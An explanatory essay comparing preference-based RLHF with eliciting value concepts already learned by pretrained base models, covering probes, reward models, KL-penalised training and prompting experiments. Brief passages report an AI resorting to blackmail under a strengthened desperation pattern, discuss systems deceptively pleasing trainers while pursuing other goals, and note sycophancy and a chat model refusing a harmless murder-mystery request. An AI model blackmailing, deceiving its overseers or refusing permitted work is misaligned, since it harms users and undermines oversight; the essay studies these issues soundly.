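# Pretrained moral concepts and preference-learned reward signals as routes to human values

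## Two ways of getting human values into a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first train it on a vast body of human writing, then train it again to behave as an assistant. The finished model needs some working sense of what people value, including which answers help, which do harm, and what counts as honest. It could learn this from the writing, which often discusses right and wrong, or from records of people choosing between answers. Developers mostly rely on recorded choices, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, call the dominant way of aligning language models with human values.

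In one such choice, a user asks what interesting flavourings would go well in beef patties. One answer suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other, more than three times as long, says that people have put mayonnaise and mustard in beef patties, that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon, and that more recipes are available on request. Asked to pick the more helpful answer, an annotator chose the one about mayonnaise. The annotator was taking part in a study by De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), *Tracing How Annotators Think*, in which new annotators judged 1,000 pairs from a public dataset collected by the AI company Anthropic. The interface blurred the text except where the reader's mouse passed over it, and this annotator's attention settled on the remark about the weapon.

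It is unclear what the choice revealed about human values. The annotator, who was paid $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, may have enjoyed the joke, taken length for effort, liked the offer of further recipes, or wanted to be done. An ordinary preference dataset records only which response won, and the training procedure has to learn from that.

### Base models, activations and probes

A base model is a language model that has had only the first stage of training. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) describes this stage as learning to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The training procedure shows the model the start of a passage and adjusts its weights to make the token that came next in the original more probable, without anyone marking sentences as true or kind. All the later training that turns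 a base model into an assistant is called post-training.

Predicting text well requires knowledge of people's judgements, including the bad ones. A model can predict a novel better if it can anticipate what each character will be ashamed of. But learning to predict a judgement does not mean endorsing it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which developers want the model to be aware of but not to assert in half of its answers.

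A base model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token, called the activation and written h. To represent a whole sentence, researchers often take the activation at the final token, as *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) does, or average over the tokens. An activation with d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space. If the activations shift steadily along a line in that space as the sentences go from describing kind acts to cruel ones, that line is a direction for that concept. The existence of such a direction is an assumption that needs to be checked for each concept.

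A linear probe is the usual check. It is a very simple classifier, which computes

score = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and b is a constant that sets where "no" turns into "yes". Take an invented activation with three entries, h = (0.4, −0.3, 1.0), with w = (1, −2, 0.5) and b = −0.5. The score is 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. To read the score as a probability, one passes it through the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns 1 into about 0.73.

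The weights w are the direction, and there are several ways to find them. One is to fit them to labelled examples by logistic regression. Another, which *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) describes as difference-in-means, is to subtract the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples. The recipe in *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) uses pairs of sentences that are identical except for the word carrying the concept, and varies the sentence structure from pair to pair so that the subtraction cancels everything else. Without such carefully chosen examples, a probe can score well by memorising individual words.

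### The preference route

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) documents the preference route in unusual detail, and the beef-patty pair comes from its data. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model of 52 billion parameters and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two possible answers. In a separate exercise, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer. The researchers largely left the meanings of "helpful" and "harmful" to the workers' intuitions. The first batch held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmfulness.

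To turn choices into numbers, one needs an assumption about how choices arise. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every answer to a given prompt has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

If two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. The chance of preferring the higher-scoring answer is about 73% with a gap of 1 and about 88% with a gap of 2. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. The scores can therefore be used to rank two answers to the same question, but not to tell whether either is good. Bradley-Terry also gives each answer one score for all raters. If half the raters want bluntness and half want tact, a blunt answer and a tactful one get nearly equal scores.

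A reward model estimates these scores. Rafailov and colleagues describe the usual construction, which adds a linear layer that outputs a single number on top of a language model and trains the whole network to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen answer 1 higher than the rejected one, but 1.31 if it scores it 1 lower, which leads to a larger correction. Training on the beef-patty record raises the score of the mayonnaise answer and lowers the score of the teriyaki answer, and it shifts the scores of answers that the network represents similarly in the same directions.

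The last step trains the language model itself, which at this stage researchers call the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Pursued without restraint this ends badly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best policy for raw reward puts all its probability on the single top-scoring text, and that this happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. So developers subtract a penalty and maximise

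average r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ base)

for prompts x and answers y. The KL divergence is the average, over answers the policy writes, of log(policy(y|x) / base(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model found unlikely. The number β sets the price of moving away.

This objective has an exact solution. Put both terms under one average and the quantity becomes −β times the average of log[policy / (base · exp(r/β))]. Apart from a constant, that is minus β times the divergence between the policy and a target distribution, so the maximum comes where the policy equals the target:

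policy(y|x) ∝ base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by a constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives the teriyaki answer ten times the probability of the mayonnaise answer, and the reward model scores mayonnaise higher by 1. With β = 1, the probability of mayonnaise relative to teriyaki rises by a factor of e, about 2.7, so teriyaki is still 3.7 times as likely. With β = 0.1, the factor is e^10, about 22,000, and mayonnaise becomes about 2,200 times as likely as teriyaki. The same human choice can therefore shift the probabilities slightly or reverse which answer is more likely, depending on β, which raters never see. An answer with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero whatever its reward.

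Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the pretrained model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. In the setup that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the "base" model in the formula is not strictly a base model, because it has already had supervised training on good answers. Real training runs only approximate the formula. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the common algorithms optimise surrogates for this objective, and Bai and colleagues used a penalty so small (0.001) that they thought it might be unnecessary.

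### The elicitation route

Elicitation means getting a model to apply a concept it already has, without teaching the concept through new labels. It is unsupervised when it uses no human labels for the task. The three broad methods are reading the model's activations, asking it in words, and having it label data.

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, took the activation approach with BERT, an early language model that learned by filling in gaps in English books and Wikipedia. They placed verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" in question templates ("Should I lie?"), averaged the sentence vectors for each verb, and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the vectors vary most. That line explained about a quarter of the variance, and they took it as the moral direction. The moral score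 of a new phrase is its projection onto this line, scaled to run from −1 to 1, with "kill people" at one extreme. The analysis used no moral labels, but it still relied on human judgement because the researchers chose the verbs to cover positive, neutral and negative actions. The scores agreed well with people's answers in two surveys.

The same researchers also questioned BERT in words, giving it sentences of the form "[action] is a ___ behaviour" and looking at which words it put in the blank. With a model that can follow instructions, one can ask directly which of two answers is better. Saito and colleagues did this with GPT-4, at around $0.05 a judgment compared with an estimated $0.75 for a human one. Such judgments can replace the raters' choices in training a reward model, and the later steps stay the same. However, GPT-4 had already been through RLHF, so its judgments mix what it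 learned from text with what it learned from earlier raters' preferences. A base model would be better for finding out what pretraining alone supplies.

### Artifacts in choices and in text

An artifact is a pattern that holds in a dataset but not in what the dataset's makers wanted to measure. In one well-known language research task, crowdworkers read a sentence and wrote another that had to follow from it, contradict it, or do neither. Given a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, one worker wrote the contradiction that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Workers tended to use "not" in contradictions and purpose clauses in neutral sentences. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that a simple classifier could do well at identifying the relation without the original sentence. Collecting more data does not remove such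 artifacts. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) shows that when human bias affects how examples are made, realistic datasets drift further from the ideal as they grow.

Raters' choices have artifacts for much the same reasons, since people work quickly and cannot check everything. Bai and colleagues did not expect their workers to do much fact-checking, and found that these workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Because links predict raters' choices, a reward model can learn to favor them without learning anything about what makes an answer helpful. Length is a better-known example, with a consistent but modest effect according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026). Ghafouri and colleagues add that some raters' responses reflect no preference at all. When they dropped the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on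 harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

Human text is also an imperfect record of human values, because it reflects what people chose to write down and who got to write. Schramowski and colleagues say that BERT's moral scores mirror the unknown people behind its training text, probably English speakers of this century, and they found slightly different scores for "marry my girlfriend" and "marry my boyfriend". Word associations are probably another source of error. In a study with 29 students, the same researchers confirmed that context changes moral judgement, as with "kill" and "kill time". A direction that mostly tracked which words appear near "kill" in text would look like a moral concept on many examples but fail on "kill time".

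### Teaching a value or pointing at one

The two routes overlap, because a reward model is itself a fine-tuned base model. Its last layer computes w·h + b from the network's activations h, exactly as a probe does. A researcher who fits a probe freezes the network and looks for a w that suits the existing activations, whereas a developer who trains a reward model normally lets the preference comparisons change h as well. The choice is therefore whether to use the comparisons to teach the model what people value or only to locate a concept it already learned in pretraining.

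If comparisons only need to point the model to a concept it already has, a few good ones might be enough, and using fewer gives the model less opportunity to absorb the habits of tired annotators. But they might point to the wrong concept. A base model may represent "entertaining" and "long" as readily as "helpful", and the beef-patty choice fits the first two better. If the comparisons need to teach the model values, they carry information that the pretraining text lacks, and their artifacts are worth tolerating or fixing. Bai and colleagues raised a similar question about the policy, whether RLHF gives a model new skills or focuses it on part of what it could already do, and called it subtle and perhaps ill-defined. For reward models, researchers can at least test the question by training different base models on the same comparisons and seeing how the results differ.

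Recovering a concept from a model is different from making the model act on it, but evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence of the other. A probe may read moral wrongness from activations with high accuracy even if the model doesn't use that information when it writes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) stresses that probes pick up correlations in activations. Establishing a cause requires an intervention. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) cites a test by Elazar and colleagues, who used a probe to find the direction for a feature, removed it from the activations, and measured how much the model's performance changed. Researchers can also add the direction to the activations to steer the output.

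A recovered concept can also serve as a reward. In the formula policy ∝ base · exp(r/β), r could be a probe's score instead of a reward learned from human comparisons. Schramowski and colleagues did something close to this when they used BERT's moral direction to steer a different model, GPT-2, away from toxic text. Because the direction came from BERT, GPT-2's better behaviour is not evidence that GPT-2 had a moral direction of its own. Korbak and colleagues make a related distinction between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to get the policy close to the right one. Either problem could explain a model's bad behaviour, and reading its concepts more carefully helps only if the target was wrong.

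## The case for eliciting what pretraining has learned

Before raters compare a model's answers, pretraining has already exposed it to a vast amount of text in which people praise, blame, apologise and make excuses. Supporters of elicitation argue that a model cannot predict such text well without modelling how people evaluate things. It learns to do so from far more evidence than any set of comparisons holds, and that evidence does not contain hurried raters' mistakes. Post-training then needs only enough supervision to identify the right concept. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about concepts such as truthfulness and helpfulness: "We should not need to teach LMs much about these concepts in post-training."

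### What predicting text requires

Cosmos Institute's essay *Alignment By Default?* (2026) argues that learning to predict text should teach a model about values. Someone who makes a promise can be held to it, and someone who offers an excuse admits that there was a rule to break. A model has to keep track of such rules to continue these exchanges well. A post declaring that taxes are dumb contains no moral philosophy, but a model can learn from millions of similar posts what people complain about and what replies they get. The author calls the result a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do and what counts as a reasonable answer. On this view, post-training "selects over" the prior, so it does not have to create values from nothing.

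The essay also cites a March 2026 study that compared base and post-trained models as predictors of thousands of human decisions in strategic games. Base models predicted better by a ratio of nearly 10 to 1 in games of several rounds, where players remember and retaliate, but post-trained models did better in one-shot games. Base models therefore seem to have learned a good deal about how people behave, including when they act out of spite. However, games of retaliation hardly test whether the models have learned what people think they ought to do.

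A model can also contain information about human values without holding it in a usable form. In *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth (2020) imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they do, so in a sense it contains their values, yet nobody could find the part of it to optimise. Similarly, a molecular simulation of a forest contains trees but has no variable for "tree". However, several kinds of real neural networks, trained only to predict, have been found to represent "tree" in one neuron or along one direction.

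Wentworth argues that a real network lacks the capacity to track molecules, so it has to keep compact summaries of whatever matters at a distance and drop the rest, such as the pattern of a tree's bark. He uses the term "natural abstraction" for a summary that many different systems would arrive at. He put the chance that predictive training yields a simple representation of human values at about 70%.

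In the discussion below the essay, he wrote that he was fairly confident that the things people care about, such as cars and other humans, are natural abstractions, but much less confident that the values themselves are. This difference matters in practice for language models because a developer who wants something to optimise needs a representation of how people trade off the things they care about. A base model might have clean directions for pain, promises and money but none for those trade-offs.

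### More evidence, and different mistakes

Pretraining uses far more data than preference learning. Meta used nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million preference judgments to train its Llama 2 chat models, according to Wen and colleagues. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, according to Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. If each comparison took up 1,000 tokens, 3 million comparisons would total 3 billion tokens, or 0.3% of one trillion. The choices themselves contain even less information. Each choice between two answers holds at most one bit, so 3 million choices fit into 375 kilobytes, about the size of a short novel.

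Preference comparisons, however, directly address which of two chatbot replies is better, a question hardly anyone wrote about before 2022. Wen and colleagues built an extreme case, a set of poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their elicitation method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem favours mentioning the sun. Developers also have many practical preferences that general text cannot reveal, such as how readily a particular product should refuse a request. The advantage of pretraining is therefore greatest for concepts that most writers share, and it shrinks as the desired behaviour becomes more specific to one developer or product.

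Some of the raters' mistakes come from their working conditions. A worker who picks the longer answer because checking both would take too long is responding to the pay and the interface. Novelists and judges writing opinions don't have that reason, so a concept learned from novels and court opinions should be free of that error.

Other mistakes come from human nature, which writers share with raters. The Cosmos Institute essay concedes that models "inherit all of us" and lists bluffing, corner-cutting, sycophancy and concealment among their typical failures. It also describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail more often when Anthropic researchers strengthened an internal pattern for desperation. The researchers think such patterns come largely from pretraining. The essay offers this as evidence that models learn human dispositions from text. It is, but it also means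 that the prior contains motives for misconduct as well as the standards that condemn it.

A better defence of the claim about errors is that people write about flattery, usually with contempt, even though they enjoy it. A reader of *King Lear* can see that Goneril is flattering her father, while Lear, like a flattered rater, cannot. A base model trained on such writing may distinguish "flattering" from "helpful" even where raters confuse them. If so, the model still learns human faults from pretraining, but it may represent a fault separately from the virtue it resembles. Some method still has to select the virtue, and using rater comparisons to do so would reintroduce the flattery.

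### Pointing with bad labels

Wentworth's argument is about this last step. He holds that any data on what humans want are only a proxy for it, and that a system that optimises a proxy hard enough will go wrong. He then supposes that the data are so noisy that they fit real human values about as well as they fit the process that generated them. A learner starting from scratch would have no reason to prefer either explanation, but one with access to a pretrained network would prefer human values, because the network already has a simple representation of them and using it is the easiest way to score well. The learner might then stop there, leaving a system that, in Wentworth's words, "uses an actual model of human values as a proxy for our proxy".

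Wentworth's main worry about the labels is that, with enough data, the learner could work out how the raters behave and predict them directly, which would bring back the proxy he wanted to avoid. The data must therefore be good enough to point to human values but too poor to reveal the details of the rating process, and he says that no level of quality may meet both conditions. Developers could search for one by trial and error, keeping the systems that seem to behave well, but this would select for systems that appear to behave well, whether or not they do. He gave the mechanism a 10–20% chance of working if the simple representation exists, and about 10% overall in the short term, perhaps half that in the long term.

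An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the window can close. Suppose one answer in every pair is better, and in a fifth of the pairs only the worse answer flatters the user. Raters choose the better answer 40% of the time in those pairs and 80% of the time in the rest.

Now compare two explanations of their choices. The "values" explanation looks only at which answer is better. The best it can do is to predict the overall rate, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 72%, for every pair. The "rater" explanation also looks at flattery, so it predicts 80% for ordinary pairs and 40% for the others. Measured by the average of −log(probability given to the actual choice), the same loss that trains a reward model, the results are

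values: 0.593 per pair

rater: 0.535 per pair

With a gap of 0.058 per comparison, the data typically favour the rater explanation by a factor of e^(0.058n) after n comparisons. If we represent the ready-made concept from pretraining as a million-to-one head start for the values explanation, the data would typically cancel it after about 240 comparisons (ln(1,000,000) / 0.058 ≈ 13.8 / 0.058). Bai and colleagues' first batch of helpfulness data contained 44,000 comparisons.

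A milder taste for flattery only delays the crossover. If raters still choose the better answer 70% of the time when the worse one flatters, the gap falls to 0.0044 and the crossover comes after about 3,100 comparisons. But if raters make the wrong choice equally often in every pair, flattery doesn't help predict their choices, so the gap is zero and the values explanation keeps its lead however much data arrives. Wentworth's mechanism can therefore be robust to many random errors, but it is much less robust to a consistent bias, even a modest one.

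Gradient descent does not compare two distinct hypotheses like this, and a real network may keep the first adequate solution it finds. But a head start of a million to one is probably generous, because pretraining text also teaches how flattery works on people, so the rater explanation only has to combine two concepts the model already has. The example favours using few comparisons, or none. Wen and colleagues use none. In their method, internal coherence maximization, a base model produces its own labels and searches for a set that are consistent with one another.

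Even perfect labels would not ensure that a system adopts its trainers' goals. Evan Hubinger, replying to Wentworth, objected that a system may learn exactly what its trainers want as a fact about the world while pursuing a different objective. He thought learning an accurate concept of their wishes early might make this more likely, since the system could further its own objective by using that concept to please them. Wentworth mostly agreed, though he attributes deception to rewarding what looks good.

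*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is more hopeful. It accepts that a system can understand a concept without caring about it, but argues that having the concept early makes it more likely to shape the system's motives. The essay contrasts this with evolution, which could not make humans care about genetic fitness as such because no human had the concept until recently. This gives a reason to think training could produce motives shaped by the concept, but no estimate of how often it would.

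### Making a concept the thing a system wants

Steven Byrnes has proposed a way to do without the comparisons. His *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* concerns a hypothetical future system that learns roughly as a brain does. Its world-model produces thoughts, and its value function scores how appealing each thought is. Byrnes treats a thought's score as something like a weighted average of the scores of the concepts in it. In his example, a person who comes to adore the moon will like the idea of moon trading cards and hate the idea of a villain blowing the moon up, without having been taught about either.

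Under the plan, developers let the system learn from human language and video until it has the concept of "human flourishing". They look for the activations that occur when, for example, someone in a video says the words, then use interpretability tools to check what else triggers them. Finally, they edit the value function so that this concept scores very high and, in the simplest version, everything else scores zero. Byrnes prefers "human flourishing" to "I am being helpful" because developers can find the first concept while the system passively watches videos. To find the second, they would have to catch the system being sincerely helpful, and its behaviour would look the same if it were only pretending.

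No rater scores the system's answers, so the system has no rater to model. But the plan then depends entirely on finding the right concept. Byrnes asks how one would know that the activations represent human flourishing and not a person saying the words "human flourishing". A commenter argued that nobody can value what they cannot perceive. Byrnes replied that people can care about creatures too far away ever to reach. The commenter then explained that the problem was with things one cannot tell apart. Someone who cannot distinguish a genuine smile from a pained one, for example, can only care about the curve of the lips. More careful probing is the only part of the plan that addresses this problem.

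Another difficulty is that the concept is a bundle of associations that fit the world as people have described it so far. As the system learns more and the world changes, these associations may stop fitting together, and the plan leaves the system to decide which to keep. Byrnes calls the plan mediocre and says he cannot predict where it would lead. In his later *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he writes that he does not know how to install a complicated goal, described in natural language, in a system that pursues its goals ruthlessly. He thinks simple or concrete concepts may be easier to install, but his work now draws mainly on human social instincts such as sympathy and the wish for approval.

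### How much assistant behaviour a base model already has

Nobody has built Byrnes's system, but researchers can use current language models to test the claim that a little supervision has a large effect. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023, after they had produced a good assistant by fine-tuning a model on only 1,000 examples. According to this hypothesis, a model learns its abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and post-training mainly selects the assistant-like part of what it can already do.

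Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with its base model on 1,000 queries. At each position in the chat model's answers, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. Where the two models differed, the tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" or "However", or part of refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot".

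These percentages understate the difference between the base model and the chat model. The base model always continued text that the chat model had written, so once the chat model had opened with an apology, the base model only had to predict how the apology would continue. Some tokens also matter more than others. In reply to a request for help with torture, the choice between "Sorry" and "First" determines nearly everything morally important about the response, but it counts as only one token. Post-training that changed only 5% of tokens could still have changed most of the decisions that involve values.

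The same researchers then tried to get assistant behaviour from base models without further training. Their prompt, URIAL, consists of a paragraph of instructions and three sample exchanges, 1,011 tokens in total. The exchanges cover renewable energy, advice on interrogating a suspect lawfully, and a refusal to suggest ways of torturing a friend who stole money. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary requests on several qualities, each from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT scored the safety of the answers to 200 malicious requests.

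| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, bare question-and-answer template | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Base model, three plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 |
| Base model, three examples retrieved to match each request | 3.98 | 2.17 |
| Base model, URIAL with three examples | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| Base model, URIAL with eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 |
| Chat model, trained with RLHF | 4.10 | 5.00 |

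With stronger base models, URIAL overtook post-training on the average of all six qualities, scoring 4.63 against 4.44 with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and 4.74 against 4.67 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. It also avoided some errors and refusals that post-training introduced. The post-trained Mistral wrongly answered that Facebook had not changed its name, which the base model got right, and the large Llama 2 chat model refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

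The most telling result for elicitation comes from a shorter prompt in which Lin and colleagues kept only the renewable-energy example. The large Llama 2 base model received instructions not to produce harmful, unethical or illegal content, but no moral examples. Its safety score was 4.88, compared with 1.50 for the bare template. Without being given definitions of "harmful" or "unethical", it applied the words to 200 malicious requests much as its assessor would have, which is good evidence that pretraining had taught it what people mean by them.

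The 1.50 is also evidence, since it shows that with nothing in the prompt about ethics, the same model mostly went along with malicious requests. The Cosmos Institute essay proposes that its thesis would be false if changing the framing of the prompt did not make base models behave in more or less human ways. Base models plainly pass that test, but so would a system with no commitments. The essay raises this objection itself, noting that an actor who plays saints and villains equally well is not thereby a saint. It replies that the actor has still absorbed the norms on which post-training relies. This defends the claim that post-training has something to select from, but gives up any claim that the model would behave well without that selection.

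The prompt was not independent of human raters either. Lin and colleagues took the instructions from Llama 2 chat and modelled the style of the sample answers on ChatGPT, and both models had been through preference training. They supposed that ChatGPT's frequent use of lists came from its reward model. A short prompt can carry over what raters liked, including habits unrelated to values.

Lake and colleagues asked how closely a prompted base model can copy a particular post-trained one. They used 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, with 434 questions on disputed topics and 50 open-ended questions from online forums. For each question, they took five answers from the base model and compared the closest one with an answer from the chat model. They measured overlap as the number of distinct word stems that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in at least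 one. If two answers have 100 distinct stems each and share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33.

With the best prompt, the Llama 2 base model's answers overlapped with the chat model's by 0.33 on the open-ended questions and 0.31 on the disputed ones. Two answers by the chat model to the same question overlapped by 0.34 and 0.36 on average, so the base model's answers were about as similar to the chat model's as the chat model's were to each other. However, this prompt included a summary of the chat model's own answer to the question. The base model could write the answer from that summary, which is strong evidence that it has the necessary knowledge and style. The experiment provides little evidence about what position the model would take without the summary, which already supplied one.

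Lake and colleagues also found that on disputed questions, such as whether the gender wage gap is a myth, the base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model mostly presented both sides. The chat model's longer answers covered most of the useful content scattered over several base-model answers, so post-training had added little information but had changed how the model handles controversy. Whether to take a side or present both is a question of values, and the base model could do either.

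## The case for learning from human comparisons

A base model could either take a side or present both sides, and developers mostly use human comparisons to settle which it does. Researchers developed this method on simulated robots and video games before applying it to chatbots. Its appeal was that people can often recognise behaviour they want even when they cannot define or perform it themselves.

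### Why developers adopted comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn a reward, so somebody has to write a formula for the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is not clear how to write the formula in terms of the robot's sensors, and a rough version often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Demonstrating the task doesn't help if the robot's body is very unlike a human one. So they showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. One network learned to predict the choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, and the program trained on that network's predictions.

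The researchers used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips and land upright. On eight standard robot tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as the true reward formula. Atari games were harder, and even with 5,500 comparisons the program never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people gave comparisons more consistently.

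*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 175 billion parameters, to produce InstructGPT. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by contractors. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking compared every pair of answers, giving between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained the fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, left out the human-written answers and collected further comparisons on answers from improved versions of the model.

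| | Ouyang and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 175 billion parameters | 52 billion parameters |
| Raters | About 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test | US crowdworkers, chosen for their writing; about 20 supplied most of the early data |
| Human-written answers | About 13,000 prompts | None |
| Comparisons | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | About 118,000 pairs for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness |
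| Agreement | 73% between raters | 63% between raters and researchers |

Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the full GPT-3, a model over 100 times larger. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT won 85% of its comparisons with GPT-3, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. Some of the gain came from training on human-written answers, but InstructGPT also won about 73% of comparisons with a model trained on those alone. On tasks where the answer had to stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final training run took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

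The win rates are limited as evidence about values because the raters who judged the results were similar to those who supplied the training data. A shared taste for confident answers, for example, would have influenced both the data and the judgments. Ouyang and colleagues also had a separate group of raters, who had produced no training data, judge the results, and this group liked InstructGPT about as much. The preference was therefore not peculiar to one team, though it could still reflect habits that paid raters share.

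Bai and colleagues tested their reward model more independently on comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that Anthropic researchers had written earlier. The model chose the intended answer 86% of the time, well above plain language models and above the 75% that another laboratory reported for people. Crowdworkers also preferred the final assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues advise caution about that figure.

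### Choosing among the standards in text

Pretraining text contains the standards of both hospice nurses and internet trolls, and learning to predict both does not determine which a model should follow. Defenders of comparisons conclude that people have to choose. Their premise is sound, since the large Llama 2 base model that Lin and colleagues tested mostly complied with malicious requests until its prompt ruled them out. But this result also suggests that people can make much of that choice by writing a few sentences in the prompt.

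Training on comparisons did beat prompting in 2022. The prompt that lost to InstructGPT in 71% of cases was the best that two researchers had found after each spent an hour searching. Bai and colleagues started from a model they had already trained to behave as if its prompt contained exemplary dialogues, and crowdworkers still preferred the versions trained on comparisons. Lin and colleagues' later results suggest that this advantage can shrink or disappear with stronger base models.

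Comparisons select a specific standard, which is sometimes too narrow. A reward model that Bai and colleagues trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and one trained mainly on harmlessness did just as badly on helpfulness. Training on a mixture of the two datasets largely solved the problem, particularly in larger models. Raters' choices therefore depend heavily on the question developers ask them.

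### Choices and stated values

People who write about honesty usually praise it, but they may still pick a reassuring answer over a blunt one. Defenders of learning from comparisons treat the choice as better evidence of what people value, because choosing between answers requires a trade-off that praising honesty in general does not.

One robot experiment by Christiano and colleagues supports learning from human comparisons. The reward formula for a simulated robot called Ant included a bonus for staying upright. The researchers asked human raters to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. Training on these comparisons worked significantly better than training on comparisons computed automatically from the formula, although the experiment with human raters was run only once. The formula and the instruction expressed nearly the same standard, but people applying it case by case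 conveyed more than the formula did.

In other cases the stated value is the better guide. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers still often chose answers with dead links. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects more generally that people partly form their preferences during an interaction, so a choice does not simply reveal a preference they already had. If so, the choice may depend as much on how the interface presents the options as on anything the rater would later endorse.

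Text contains particular cases as well as general statements. Court judgments, advice columns and family quarrels often give more context than a rater gets. InstructGPT's raters had to guess a stranger's purpose from the prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues stopped asking them whether an answer was potentially harmful because this took too much speculation about how someone would use the answer. Comparisons work best when raters can see what matters in the output itself, as with a robot's posture or a joke.

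### Wants that no corpus records

A company may want its assistant to sound a certain way, and a user may want replies in a style that suits only her. A base model cannot have learned these preferences if nobody has written about them, just as it could not have guessed that Wen and colleagues wanted poems that mentioned the sun.

Some evidence suggests that training on data from the product itself matters. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The public collections mostly covered tasks with checkable answers, such as classification, whereas about 57% of customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. However, InstructGPT had learned from human-written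 answers as well as comparisons, so the result supports using product data in general and doesn't isolate the effect of comparisons.

Local standards can also appear in text. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on posts from particular Reddit communities produced outputs that those communities preferred. A private person or the team behind a new product has no such archive, but can often state a wish directly. Someone can ask for poems that mention the sun, for example, while a learner would need many pairs of poems to infer that wish with confidence. Comparisons are hard to replace only when the wish is both local and difficult to put into words, as a company's tone of voice may be, and even then the comparisons have to come from the people concerned.

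### Correcting errors with new comparisons

When a model goes wrong, developers can show raters its new behaviour and train on their choices. In one version of their experiment, Christiano and colleagues left out this step and collected all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The comparisons were all correct, because they came from the game's true score, but they covered too little of what the program would later do. The researchers concluded that feedback generally has to continue during training.

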